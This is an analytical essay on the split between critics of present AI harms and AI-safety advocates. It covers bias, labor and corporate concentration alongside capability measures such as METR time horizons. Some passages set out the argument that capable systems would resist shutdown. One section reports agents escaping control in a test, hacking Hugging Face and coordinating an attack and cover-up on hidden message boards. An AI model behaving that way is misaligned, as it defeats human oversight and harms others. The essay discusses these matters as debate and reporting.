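# Critics of present AI harms after the capability gains: the case from corporate power, labor, surveillance and bias

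## The dispute over which AI harms to put first

Present-harm critics are researchers, journalists and campaigners who hold that the harms artificial intelligence already causes should take priority over the risk of losing control of future AI. They point to biased decisions about jobs and credit, surveillance, lost work, and the growing power of a few technology companies. The other side worries most about what happens once AI systems can rival humanity for control. Both groups want AI to turn out well for people, and both doubt that the companies building it take their responsibilities seriously. But they have spent years arguing over which problem should get the money, researchers and laws.

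The two camps are usually called "AI ethics" and "AI safety" (or "alignment"). In the safety camp's terms, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The safety camp's central fear is that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could bring about a loss of control, which, if permanent, would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

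The dispute reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and neglected harms the industry was already causing. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) warn against treating AI safety and AI ethics researchers as separate camps, since many people hold views from both. They do find that the camps disagree on one fairly basic point. Safety researchers generally think that someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers generally think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future.

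Bristow and colleagues also reject the common labels "near-term" and "long-term", because bias and inequality will not disappear soon and failures of control could do serious damage within a decade. Häggström's *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) drops the labels for a similar reason. As late as 2021, forecasts tended to put the decisive breakthrough in AI decades away, but by 2024 many put it less than ten years away.

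### The argument from weak AI

Many present-harm critics once backed their low estimate with an argument about what language models are. A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Spelled out, the argument goes:

1. Language models only recombine text.
2. Something that only recombines text cannot plan or pursue goals.
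3. So AI takeover is fiction.
4. So attention belongs to present harms.

Steps 1 and 2 express capability skepticism, the view that current AI lacks the abilities that would make it dangerous in its own right and will not gain them soon. To illustrate the tone of step 3, Häggström quotes the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker, who in 2023 called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story".

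The best-known image for step 1, the "stochastic parrot", comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. ("Stochastic" means governed by probabilities, which is how the model picks each next word.) Their argument draws on linguistics, in which a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. The training data contains only the forms. They concluded that a system trained only on forms has no access to meanings, so it produces text without any intent to communicate or any model of the world. On this view, readers supply whatever coherence the text seems to have.

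Most of Bender and colleagues' paper concerns cost, data and bias. It is not about takeover, though a reader could easily infer "cannot plan" from "no model of the world". They cited an estimate that training one translation model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tons of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about 5 tons a year. They argued that text from the internet overrepresents people who already dominate public life, so making a dataset bigger does not make it fairer, and that developers were collecting more text than they could document. They also described the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

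The point about meaning supported this case, because people trust fluent text even when no one meant anything by it, and so absorb its prejudices and errors. Some of the harms the critics listed never depended on models being weak. They noted, for example, that larger models revealed personal information from their training data more easily than smaller ones did.

The slogan spread further than the paper did. *The left is missing out on AI*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, traces it from academic linguistics to magazines such as *The Nation* and *n+1*, and to the writer Cory Doctorow's "spicy autocomplete". Bender had written that training on form alone "cannot in principle" lead a model to learn meaning. The essay points out that "in principle" makes this a philosophical thesis, which no improvement in performance could overturn, but readers who encountered it third-hand took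 it for a finding about what the machines can do. Some critics still deny the gains themselves. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that claims about capabilities extrapolate from finite sets of test questions and lack support.

### What AI can do in late 2026

Step 1 was roughly accurate for older systems. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a columnist for the magazine The Argument typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, an early model that had learned only to continue text. It continued the sentence with invented biography, because in ordinary writing an answer seldom follows such a phrase. Developers now also train models to follow instructions, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that score well with people or automatic checks. One reader objected under the column that the result is still a next-word predictor with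 different probabilities. That seems a fair account of the output, but it sets no obvious limit on what such a predictor can do.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has the most widely cited measure of how far the upper limit of AI capability has risen. Its researchers pay skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long each one takes. They then run an AI agent on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that this figure measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI can work unattended, and that a horizon of eight hours does not mean AI can do every job with an eight-hour day.

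GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart had shown horizons doubling every four months, and in its November update, which adds much longer tasks, METR found some capabilities still growing exponentially. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the record to rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. By March a new model had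 reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative.

The trend deserves more trust than any individual estimate. Cotra gave that 12-hour estimate a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that systematic errors in the human timings could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

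This matters for step 2 because of what the long tasks involve. METR's example is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier attempts. To finish, an agent has to work toward a fixed goal and change its approach when something fails. Agents do complete such tasks, whether or not one calls this planning.

Recent results in mathematics further challenge step 1. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a standard estimate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each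 step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it a day later with several checking programs. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) says that Alpöge steered the search and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

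Bender's complaint about finite test sets has some force against benchmark scores, since a model may have learned the answers or a shortcut to them. It has little force against the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before, because there was no existing proof to copy. If recombining old text can produce a proof that mathematicians had sought for 167 years, then the word "only" in step 1 no longer implies any meaningful limit on what a model can do.

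The gains are uneven. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own daily work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons that forecasters infer from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google measured in their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons are 33 and 41 times too long.

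These are good reasons to doubt the boldest forecasts. They don't support step 2, which denies that such systems can plan at all, because a system with a horizon 33 times shorter can still plan within that horizon.

### Capability without understanding

A critic can accept all of this and still insist that language models understand nothing, because what a system can do is a separate question from whether it understands, or has a mind at all. The Riemann proof shows how far apart the two can be. Alpöge tried to produce a version that people could read, but it ran past 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". So mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true without yet knowing why, and anyone can rely on the result without deciding whether Claude knows why.

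The case for existential risk has the same structure. Häggström sets it out in three premises: it is possible to build a machine vastly better than humans at the cognitive work needed to take over the world; people could do so in the not-too-distant future; and unless they make sure the machine's goals fit human values, it may develop very different goals and put those ahead of human welfare. Häggström does not include consciousness or an understanding of what words mean among the premises.

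A goal in this argument is whatever outcome a system's behavior steers toward, so a system can have one without having a mind. A chess program steers toward checkmate and blocks attempts to prevent it without understanding what a king is. Häggström's explanation of why goals could make a system dangerous doesn't require a mind either. A system can reach almost any outcome more easily if it keeps running and gathers resources, so a sufficiently capable system would tend to resist being switched off, whatever its final goal.

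The older argument therefore depends on an ambiguity in "only recombines text". If the phrase means that models don't grasp meaning, it may be true, but we can't conclude anything from it about danger. If it means that models are limited in what they can do, it would matter a great deal, but the evidence of 2026 is against it. Even if Bender is right about meaning, steps 2 and 3 still lack support.

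None of this shows that takeover is likely. Häggström's premise about goals is still disputed, and the column in The Argument grants that there are reasons to think AI will never develop a will that could turn against people. Agents have sometimes acted outside the limits their developers set, but it would take a separate argument to show what that implies about future systems.

### Three claims about priority

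Step 4 could be true even if the argument for it fails. How much of it could be true depends on what "attention belongs to present harms" means, and people have used such words to make at least three different claims.

- The modest priority claim: present harms deserve more attention than they get. Example: "Regulators should check hiring software for bias far more often than they do now."
- The comparative priority claim: present harms deserve more attention than misalignment does. Example: "If the government can afford only one new AI office, that office should audit hiring software before it studies runaway AI."
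- The exclusive priority claim: misalignment deserves almost no attention. Example: "Governments should stop paying for research on AI takeover."

The modest claim needs much less support than the exclusive claim. It requires only that the harms are real and neglected, and even people who most fear an AI takeover can agree to it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, considers the prospect of AI replacing humans as the leading intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. In the same sentence, which Häggström quotes, Hinton adds that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". The exclusive claim requires either a near-zero chance of catastrophe or a reason to think that work on misalignment is useless. The argument from weak AI seemed to establish the near-zero chance, so the exclusive claim is weakened most when that argument fails.

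Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that extinction risk from AI should not rank above many present risks. They were responding to a public statement of May 2023 that called for making it a global priority. They grant that today's models arguably have "a form of intelligence and understanding", and their argument does not depend on the models being stochastic parrots. They consider some research on extinction worthwhile, but think that public attention is finite and that extinction by AI is very unlikely. AI, they say, depends on people to run the mines, power plants and chip factories that sustain it, and each step toward automating those would give people a chance to intervene.

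That is still a judgment about what machines can do, so it could change as they improve. The following sections cover which of the three claims still holds once a critic accepts that AI is capable and improving fast.

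## Which critics accept the capability gains and what they now argue

The case for putting present harms first might survive without the argument from weak AI, but somebody has to make it that way. Public statements from 2025 and 2026 put critics into three rough groups:

- Some deny that the gains are real, or that they amount to much.
- Some accept the gains but rank misalignment low, usually because they worry more about what people will do with AI.
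- Some accept both the gains and the risk.

Most of these critics were writing about politics and did not set out to assess AI systems, so a line such as "AI won't kill us all" is weak evidence of what the writer thinks a model can do. Several fit their group only loosely.

### Critics who deny the gains

Spectre's *Toward AI Realism* calls these people "debunkers". Some are just tired of the chatter, and others think trained machines will never do what brains do.

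Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, gave several interviews in 2026. On October 1, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused tech leaders of marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as all-knowing and superintelligent. The occasion was a set of voluntary safety standards that President Trump and the heads of several AI companies had signed two days earlier (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*).

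Gebru went further on November 5, telling Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that she keeps having to explain to reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist". She interprets billionaires' warnings of doom as a coded message that AI will bring utopia if they control it and an apocalypse if they don't. She linked the latest warnings to defense contracts and to the expected stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic.

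Both remarks are compatible with the view that AI has improved a great deal since 2021, which somebody could hold without believing in machine gods. Gebru belongs in this group mainly because in June she described AI research to Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, as "corporate-driven and sloppy". One of her examples was that researchers test systems on the data they trained them on. If she is right, published scores overstate what AI can do.

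All these interviews came before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so we can't know from them how she would respond to it. Her word "unreliable" is less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent that ignores its instructions is unreliable, and that is exactly what people who worry about loss of control fear.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna take the firmest position. In *The AI Con* (2025), they present AI as a swindle that enriches the people selling it. Transformer quotes their prediction that AI won't replace your job but will make it "a lot shittier".

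In her encyclopedia article, Bender explains how chatbots could fool people. To understand a sentence, people ask what its author meant, so they have to imagine a mind behind it. They do this by reflex, even when a machine produced the words. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a simple program that turned users' statements back into questions. He was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Bender thinks chatbots trigger the same reflex. On her account, testers who see "reasoning" in a language model may be misreading a system that only outputs likely next words.

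This explains well why people overrate a chatbot in conversation. It doesn't explain results that a computer has checked, since a proof checker has no such reflex. Bender and Hanna were still as critical in the autumn. They mocked a run of essays about "superhuman AI" in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), an episode of their podcast. In November, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026) accused leading Democrats of cozying up to "AI safety" grifters.

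Richard Seymour, a British socialist writer, is harder to classify. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), he argued that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, quotes a post in which Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit". Those statements reject the risk but do not necessarily reject the capability gains, so he fits this group less securely than Bender does. Branko Marcetic was plainer about the technology in another Jacobin article that month, *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). He complains that overstated claims have pushed AI into war and health care when it is "clearly not ready for prime time".

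Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and longtime critic of the industry, is hard to classify. On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives. Two days later, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) dismissed extinction by 2030 as an absurd fantasy. But he also wrote that AI poses many real risks, granted that some of what Coxon said was true, and defended him against personal attacks.

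### Critics who accept the gains but rank misalignment low

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the clearest version of this case on December 2, 2025, in a keynote at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. Nearly 10,000 people attended, according to Princeton University's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025). In her abstract, NeurIPS's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, she argues that people who fear AI and people who celebrate it are both wrong to focus on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can. In her view, a technology upends a society by making something cheap, easy and plentiful that people already wanted. What she calls "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence" can do that long before AGI arrives, if it ever does.

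The damage comes from losing the difficulty, because societies use difficulty as evidence. A thoughtful application letter used to show that the applicant had spent an evening on it, which helped employers find the people who really wanted the job. Employers can't use letters this way once a model writes them in seconds. Tufekci sees AI doing the same to proof of accuracy, authenticity, sincerity and even of being human. She compares this to the printing press, which she holds responsible for religious wars that killed proportionally more people than all later major wars and pandemics combined. She may overstate printing's role in those wars, but her argument about losing difficulty doesn't depend on it.

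An audience member objected that researchers already knew about immediate harms such as chatbot addiction. Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They’re Creating*, citing The Atlantic, quotes the speaker's reply, "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction." The speaker gave a lecture under the same title in Britain six months later, according to Fulbright's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares about AI?* (2026), so further progress had apparently not changed her mind.

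Tufekci's argument about proof gets stronger as AI improves, because a better model can fake more kinds of evidence. Her case for setting misalignment aside is weaker. She says generative AI is no more a slowly improving human mind than cars were horseless carriages, but cars did outrun horses. A machine that works nothing like a person can still beat people at the tasks that matter for taking control.

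Carl Franzen, a technology journalist, states the ranking more directly in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). He accepts that AI might become powerful enough to threaten humanity, but sees a much higher risk that people will use AI to oppress and kill each other. He gives two reasons not to worry much about the threat from AI itself. He thinks an AI that powerful would be intelligent enough to value our existence, and that if it did attack, people could fight back with equally powerful AIs on their side. The first reason assumes that good values come with intelligence, which defenders of the existential-risk argument deny. The second assumes that somebody has aligned those other AIs.

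Franzen is also an awkward example of a present-harm critic. He has been a fan of generative AI since he first tried ChatGPT in late 2022, so he had no argument that AI was weak to give up. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", are probably the best known in this group. A later section covers their argument.

Other writers try to avoid the question of capability. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* argues that calling something hype is a technical claim about whether it works, whereas AI is a series of political projects. It adds that getting rid of all the hype would solve hardly any of the problems. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, took a similar approach in December 2023. According to Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025), she sidestepped Politico's question about which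 technology was the most overhyped.

Setting capability aside makes sense, because a political case that rests on a chatbot's mistakes will need rewriting every time the chatbot improves. But an argument that does this can't show that present harms deserve more attention than misalignment, because it leaves out much of the evidence about how likely a loss of control is.

### Critics who accept both the gains and the risk

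Events in the summer of 2026 gave left-wing writers a new reason to take misalignment seriously. In late July, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to a more detailed account in August, about 1,200 agents had planned the attack, and then the attempted cover-up, on secret message boards they had built. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own agents had also broken into other companies' systems.

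Futrelle (2026) tells this story in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation, and wants aggressive regulation. He compares the reports to cockroaches, since a person who spots one can expect more. He writes that the agents showed no superhuman intelligence but were well coordinated and very persistent. So his fear doesn't depend on AGI either, which puts him closer to Tufekci than the headline suggests. The Nation is also the magazine Transformer had quoted for the view that AI knows things only as a calculator knows that 2 plus 3 is 5.

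In an article first published in Jacobin, Leigh Phillips responds to people like Seymour. Left-wing writers often dismiss warnings about AI as "criti-hype", a word the scholar Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies behind it. Phillips grants that Silicon Valley earned this suspicion by overpromising on cryptocurrency and the metaverse, but uses the story of the boy who cried wolf to point out that a real danger can follow false alarms. Phillips adds that many people who want stronger precautions are academics, regulators and whistleblowers, whose warnings should be judged on the evidence.

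Phillips's examples include Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of a systemic risk to banks' infrastructure. Bailey's warning shows that someone outside the industry takes capable AI seriously, but it isn't evidence that AI systems will pursue ends of their own. Phillips says that advanced AI could be far more dangerous than skeptics admit, even if extinction is not especially plausible.

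The journalist Garrison Lovely held both views before most of the recent gains. In his 2024 Jacobin cover story, *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, he warned that some of the world's richest men might be deciding humanity's fate. In *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism*, he complained that the left was not seriously engaging with AI. Friends told him that capitalism was the real misaligned superintelligence, but this did not reassure him.

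Lovely's book *Obsolete* treats the replacement of human workers as a political problem. According to Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?*, he argues that a tiny group of people with enormous resources is trying to make everyone else obsolete, and that the companies have been candid about it. The review concludes that managing AI's threats, from lost work to security dangers, will mean confronting the industry's concentrated power. On this view, ranking the harms matters less, because the same companies are driving all of them.

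### The quarrel over whether the left dismisses AI

These differences became an open argument early in 2026, beginning with *The left is missing out on AI*, the Transformer essay by Dan Kagan-Kans that traced the "stochastic parrot" slogan through left-wing magazines. Kagan-Kans accused the left of deciding to hate, mock and ignore AI all at once, and of ceding serious debate about it to the right.

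Kagan-Kans compared the "autocomplete" view to climate denial. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, but its molecules absorb enough infrared radiation to warm the planet. Likewise, good prediction requires more than the phrase "it just predicts the next word" suggests. He also warned that people who believe AI is fake see no need to plan for it, since they can wait for the bubble to burst. In the autumn of 2025 the magazine n+1 predicted that AI's improvement would stall, and within weeks three much stronger models came out.

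He didn't think the skeptics had been foolish to start with. Executives who say their product might destroy the world, and then build it anyway, invite disbelief. He thought the doubts lasted because the researchers most optimistic about progress tended to leave universities for companies, which could offer more computing power. Readers who trust academics and distrust companies therefore hear mostly from doubters.

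Brian Merchant, who writes the newsletter Blood in the Machine, replied about a week later in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He noted that polls show more Americans are worried about AI than excited by it. Local coalitions were fighting data centers and often winning. Proposed AI laws had majority support in states such as New York and California, and the public had cheered the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly to stop studios from using AI against them. Merchant credited much of this to left-liberal criticism, but acknowledged that AI executives had helped by advertising their plans to automate the world's jobs. He suspected that those who accused the left of ignorance were trying to change the terms of the debate.

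Kagan-Kans was asking whether the left's intellectuals describe the technology correctly, while Merchant was asking whether their side is gaining ground. These are separate questions, because a movement can win public support while being wrong about what a language model can do.

Merchant falls somewhere between the people who deny the gains and the people who accept them. In a conversation published by the Carnegie Endowment, he said that he wouldn't call AI useless and that there isn't much controversy over whether it can write code. He worries about what managers do with it. Hayes, in *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, opens an interview with him by asking what happens when a technology "doesn't have to work particularly well to remake the world".

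Catherine Bracy, whose organization TechEquity leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California, then mostly sided with Kagan-Kans in *The Critics are Right*. She agrees with Merchant that the left is doing better than its critics think, but credits much of that to the industry's terrible behavior. She thinks the left talks too much in abstractions such as "algorithmic bias", while the right talks about children, relationships and the dignity of work. And a movement can't tell people what their future with AI should look like if it has already told them that AI is unimportant.

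Bracy had recently attended a conference in New Orleans where people from across the political spectrum wrote a joint declaration on "pro-human" AI. The host was the Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 pause letter had set the two camps against each other.

Bracy says it "doesn't really matter", at least politically, whether AI is as transformative as its makers claim, because it is already reshaping society. This seems right about whether to regulate AI, but how to regulate it seems to depend on how well the software works. If the software is bad at the job, a law might stop managers from firing people based on its output. If it's good at the job, those people will need another source of income, which a rule about faulty software won't provide.

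### Whether the critics changed their reasons

In September 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper remarked that the "real problems" critics contrast with existential risk had changed from algorithmic bias to agent swarms and killer robots. If so, some critics may be keeping their conclusion while changing their arguments for it, which would be a good reason to distrust the conclusion.

The list of harms has changed. That same month, Lennard (2026) complained in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of doom and redemption distracts people from data centers and AI war machines. But the list may have changed because new people are writing it, or because of new events such as the Hugging Face attack, which nobody could have cited in 2021.

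The critics with the longest records have hardly changed their arguments. In January 2022, ten months before the release of ChatGPT, TIME's *Why Timnit Gebru Isn’t Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI's Problems* (2022) reported that Gebru wanted people to look beyond biased systems and ask who has the power to determine AI's future. That May, in Stanford HAI's *Timnit Gebru* (2022), she discussed the power structures that use AI to exploit communities. She was still criticizing bias in August 2026, when she argued in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) that the internet, which supplies the training data, "represents hegemonic views".

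Gebru also objects to the reasons people want AGI, and this objection doesn't depend on test scores or on whether AGI can be built. She and the philosopher Émile Torres have traced the goal of building it to a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she says that the link to eugenics was her main interest in the project.

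Hanna and Bender's list of harms is just as stable. In a Scientific American article written after the 2023 extinction statement, they already named wrongful arrests, spreading surveillance, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers.

Some of the arguments are much older than that. In a 1976 passage that Bender quotes, Weizenbaum accepted that computers can make judicial decisions but argued that they ought not to be given tasks that demand wisdom. Objections to killer robots are not entirely new either. In 2020 the scholar Lucy Suchman criticized automated warfare for confusing the accuracy of a strike with the accuracy of the decision about whom to strike.

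Piper's remark describes the public conversation better than individual critics. It is hard to find a prominent person who once called language models too weak to be dangerous and now says the opposite. Gebru and Bender have not conceded. Lovely was already worried in 2024, and Tufekci built her argument on AI being good enough. The change is more visible in what magazines such as The Nation print than in critics publicly changing their minds.

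The topics are old, but some of the arguments have changed, including those about work. Cory Doctorow, quoted in Transformer, says that bosses are firing productive workers and replacing them with "janky AI". LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* similarly argues that the real danger to American jobs is the economic bubble inflated by hype, and notes that some companies quietly rehired the people they claimed to have replaced. The Jacobin review of *Obsolete* opens with the opposite complaint. A software engineer dreads hearing colleagues ask, "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" Claude invariably produces an impressive solution within minutes. He has no objection to the solution, but he minds that his colleagues no longer see him as an authority and that he now feels replaceable.

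Evidence for one of these complaints counts against the other. Employers will eventually want their workers back if AI can't do the work, but not if it can. The argument about corporate power also depends on whether AI works. If AI is a con, the companies' power lasts only as long as investors keep funding them, and it should shrink when the money runs out. If AI works, a few companies control something that everyone else will come to need.

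## How AI capability turns into corporate power

Power concentration means that a few firms, officials or people come to hold a growing share of economic, political or military power. The AI Now Institute, a research and policy group that started in 2017, has made one of the most detailed cases that AI is causing it. Put in order, the argument has five steps:

1. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, costs so much to build that only a few firms can afford it.
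2. Those firms, or their close partners, also own the chips, the data centers and the products through which people reach AI.
3. Customers and governments come to depend on them.
4. The firms turn their revenue, and this dependence, into political influence.
5. They use the influence to protect their position, which brings in more revenue.

Some of these steps need AI to work well. Others need only people who believe that it does, or soon will.

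### The AI Now Institute's two reports

In *Confronting Tech Power* (2023), the AI Now Institute claimed that "there is no AI without Big Tech", by which it mainly meant Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. It credited them with three advantages. They hold the most data about people's behavior. They run the computers that other developers need, so AI start-ups, which the report called "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech", rent servers from them and hope to be bought by them. And governments see them as assets in a race with China, which makes officials reluctant to restrain them. The institute cited Microsoft's threat to restrict access to its Bing search data for customers who built potential rivals to GPT-4 as evidence that the companies were using this position against competitors.

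The evidence about cost was weaker. AI Now Institute's *Large-Scale AI Models*, a chapter of the same report, cites estimates of $20 million in computing to train PaLM, a Google language model, and $3 million a month to run ChatGPT. The ChatGPT figure was one researcher's rough calculation. These sums would rule out most universities, but a well-funded start-up could raise them. The institute also dismissed AGI as a "fuzzy term" with roots in science fiction, and said companies used it to make mass adoption of their models look inevitable.

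The second report, *Artificial Power* (2025), is more ambitious. The AI Now Institute argued that the industry's plans would disenfranchise large parts of the public "whether or not the technology even works well". It observed that the start-ups that had seemed ready to disrupt the market in 2023 had not done so. Two years later the main players were still Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, the last two backed by Big Tech companies. Drawing on more than a decade of automated decisions in banking, hiring and criminal justice, the institute also argued that these systems strengthened the institutions that used them and left the people subject to them unable to contest the results.

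The same report calls the industry a bubble. OpenAI had lost $5 billion while investors valued it at $300 billion, and the institute saw no profitable use for AI "even on the horizon". That judgment now looks wrong. After Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced their results in October 2026, Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, described demand for AI at all three as hot. But Chittum also called the spending monstrous, and strong demand doesn't guarantee that investors will recover their money.

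AI Now Institute had more to say about AGI in 2025 than in 2023. *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of its 2025 report, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If AGI is about to solve climate change, almost any harm done in building it seems justified, including the data centers' damage to the climate. The institute cites a survey, published in March 2025 before most of the recent gains, in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. But the institute also says that if anyone ever did achieve AGI, power would concentrate further in the same few hands, so its case against the companies doesn't require AGI to be impossible.

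### What it costs to compete

A developer pays to train a model before the first customer arrives, and each extra answer then costs relatively little. The developer's average cost falls as it gains customers, so a company with a hundred million users can undercut a newcomer with a thousand.

The sums are now far larger than those in the 2023 report. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on buildings, machines and other long-lasting assets in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. They expect this capital spending to reach $720–740 billion for the full year, including $220 billion by Amazon. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a figure of up to $828 billion for five companies.

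These totals overstate what it takes to enter the market. They show what the richest companies choose to spend, and part of the money pays for serving customers instead of training models. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, aren't among Fitzgerald's four. They have stayed at the frontier largely by renting data centers that other companies built. Companies outside Big Tech can therefore compete, but high costs exclude any that can't persuade investors to provide billions and a cloud company to provide the computers.

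### Who owns the chips, clouds and apps

Much of the money goes to one supplier. NVIDIA, which designs the chips that most AI developers use, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data center sales made up $107.6 billion of that. The company's gross margin was 74.8%, so it kept about $75 of every $100 in sales after paying the direct costs of its products. Companies can rarely charge so far above cost when their buyers have good alternatives.

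NVIDIA's data center customers have become more varied. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), $60.1 billion of data center revenue came from "hyperscale" customers, the giant cloud and internet companies. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses, and was nearly triple the amount a year earlier. The two groups' growth rates imply that the hyperscale share fell from about 69% to 56% over the year.

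AI Now Institute had answered this kind of evidence before the figures came out, in *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, another chapter of the 2025 report. The chapter describes CoreWeave, a young cloud company that NVIDIA had invested in. CoreWeave's financial documents showed that it was deep in debt and depended almost entirely on customers such as Microsoft, the companies it was supposed to compete with. Because CoreWeave is small and rents its chips to Microsoft, it isn't much of a rival to Microsoft. But one company's position in 2025 doesn't show who is behind all $47.5 billion.

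Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI shows how a cloud owner can gain power over a developer without buying it. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* traces this power to 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and received privileged access to its models and a chance to steer its work. Common Wealth concludes that OpenAI has been a "Microsoft satellite" ever since. According to the AI Now Institute, by 2025 Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI was paying Microsoft more than $1 billion a year for services.

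"Satellite" seems too strong, because OpenAI had gained some power. It no longer had to rely on Microsoft alone for computing, and its board could trigger a clause cutting Microsoft off from OpenAI's most advanced technology. The institute itself describes the partnership as moving from exclusivity toward mutual dependence.
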